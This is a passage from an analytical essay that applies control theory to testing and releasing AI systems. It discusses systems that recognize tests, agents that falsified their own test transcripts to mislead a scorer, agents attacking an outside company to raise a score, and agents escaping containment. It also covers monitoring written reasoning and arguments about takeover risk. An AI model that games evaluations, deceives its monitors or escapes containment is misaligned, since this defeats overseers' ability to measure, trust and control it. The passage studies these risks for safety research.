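Repeating a test helps only if a harmful system's recognition of it varies by chance from run to run. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and a harmful system behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes each test with probability one half, independently, ten clean tests cut the probability of harm to less than 0.1 per cent. But if it is equally likely to recognize the test always or never, no number of clean tests can bring the probability below 11 per cent, because a harmful system that always recognizes the test gives the same results as a harmless one.

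This is a self-confirming model like those in adaptive control, where one input that departed from the usual rule was enough to reveal the mistake. Here the developer has to either make a test that the system cannot tell from ordinary use or observe the system in ordinary use, where a harmful act does real damage. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists a related failure, in which a system's actions match its controllers' instructions because of its own decisions and not because it is responding to the instructions. The controllers' model of the system is then wrong, but they observe nothing that contradicts it until the system's actions differ from their instructions.

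A system can also score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that this is now one of the leading concerns among people who build evaluations, because it makes test results less trustworthy. The Hugging Face agents also researched ways to falsify the transcripts of their own test, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read them to check how they had reached the answer. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All the falsifications it found were small trials, but it cannot rule out larger ones that it failed to detect. In control terms, the plant was interfering with its own sensor. This is worse than noise, because an estimator can average out noise but has no basis for correcting a false reading that looks normal.

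The same investigation suggests that reading agents' written reasoning is a partial remedy. Much of what METR learned came from that reasoning, which the agents showed little interest in disguising, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen it. The reasoning acts as a second sensor, which helps most when the plant does not interfere with it. METR is not sure why the agents showed so little interest in disguising their reasoning, so a developer cannot assume that later systems will behave the same way.

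### A new plant with each model, and no agreed starting point

An engineer who learns how an aircraft responds can use that knowledge for as long as the aircraft flies. AI developers replace their models often, and a successor may have new abilities, new training and different dispositions. The closest equivalent in the running example is a gain that takes a random step of variance q with each new model. Suppose testing has cut the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.1. If q is 0.05, the developer starts on the successor with a variance of 0.15, and most of the old knowledge is still useful. If q is 1, the variance is 1.1, and the developer is no better informed than before any testing.

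Developers hope that q is small, since they often build successive models by similar methods. They can check this afterward by comparing what they expected of each new model with what they found. But that record of past steps is little evidence about a step that adds an ability none of the earlier models had.

The theory also starts from a prior, a probability distribution over plants, and nobody has one for AI systems that others would accept. Suppose a system has completed a million interactions without serious harm, and the developer plans ten million more. If every possible rate of serious harm was equally likely at the start, the chance of at least one serious harm in the next stage is about 91 per cent. If there was instead a 50 per cent chance that the system could never do serious harm, with the rest spread evenly over all rates, the chance is about one in a million. Both priors are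 crude, but they show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of prior.

The economic models take their priors from thin evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman started with a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10 per cent for existential risk, and doubled it to cover lesser disasters. Guerreiro and colleagues treat disagreement as permanent and judge policies by the regulator's beliefs. To illustrate the disagreement, they cite Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about AI's dangers, and Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who dismissed such fears as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit works whatever the firm believes, but the regulator still needs its own prior to set it.

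A minimax design needs no prior, but it does need a set of possible plants that contains the true one. If the set includes a system that behaves perfectly until it can do irreparable harm, the worst case is bad enough to rule out almost any release, and if the set leaves that system out, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Whether weak systems teach about strong ones

Supporters of gradual release argue that it exposes problems while they are still small. Each generation of systems is somewhat more capable than the last, and people find and correct its problems before releasing the next. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence for this view. It showed that agents will cooperate outside their task and attack an outside company to get a better score, and it happened while investigators could still reconstruct the events and both companies could still repair the damage. A developer who had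 kept every such system switched off would not have learned that agents behave this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a sufficiently capable AI to destroy humanity if anyone builds one with current methods, argue that this kind of learning doesn't cover the most important case, because all the evidence comes from systems too weak to cause an irreparable disaster. The first system strong enough to cause one may behave differently, and if it does, there will be no second attempt.

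Suppose that the harm a system does is its disposition to do harm multiplied by its capability, plus noise. Capability is then the input in the running example, and the information a measurement gives about the disposition grows with the square of capability. If a weak system has a tenth of the capability of a strong one, it takes 100 measurements of the weak system to learn as much about the disposition as from one measurement of the strong one. Testing weak systems many times could make up for this if the disposition stayed the same.

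Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that condition. A system that could not succeed in a harmful act may have no reason to attempt it, so its good conduct is compatible with several dispositions that would lead to different behavior only once it could succeed. More tests of weak systems would not distinguish these dispositions, for the same reason that more clean results did not help against a system that always recognized the test. Supporters of gradual release can reply that dispositions arise from training, that researchers can study how they change from one generation to the next, and that nobody has shown that the change will be abrupt where the danger begins. The two sides disagree about the size of q at a step that no developer knows it has taken.

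The dispute matters less when mistakes are recoverable. If the supporters are wrong about a system that can do only limited harm, its developers can withdraw it and learn from the failure. In Gans's model, reversibility alone raised the highest probability of harm at which a release was still worthwhile from about 0.29 to 0.39. Saligrama showed that when the loss may be permanent, a controller needs the evidence before it commits, and can run out of safe ways to get it. Wang warns that a test that limits the chance of a wrong decision cannot guarantee a benefit unless something also limits the loss. For example, a release that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01 has an expected loss of about 9.

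Developers can also test the stronger system itself before release. This removes much of the gap between the weaker and stronger systems, because the test uses the actual system at its full capability. But safety during the test then depends entirely on containment. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated in July 2026, and hundreds of them escaped while trying only to get a passing score.
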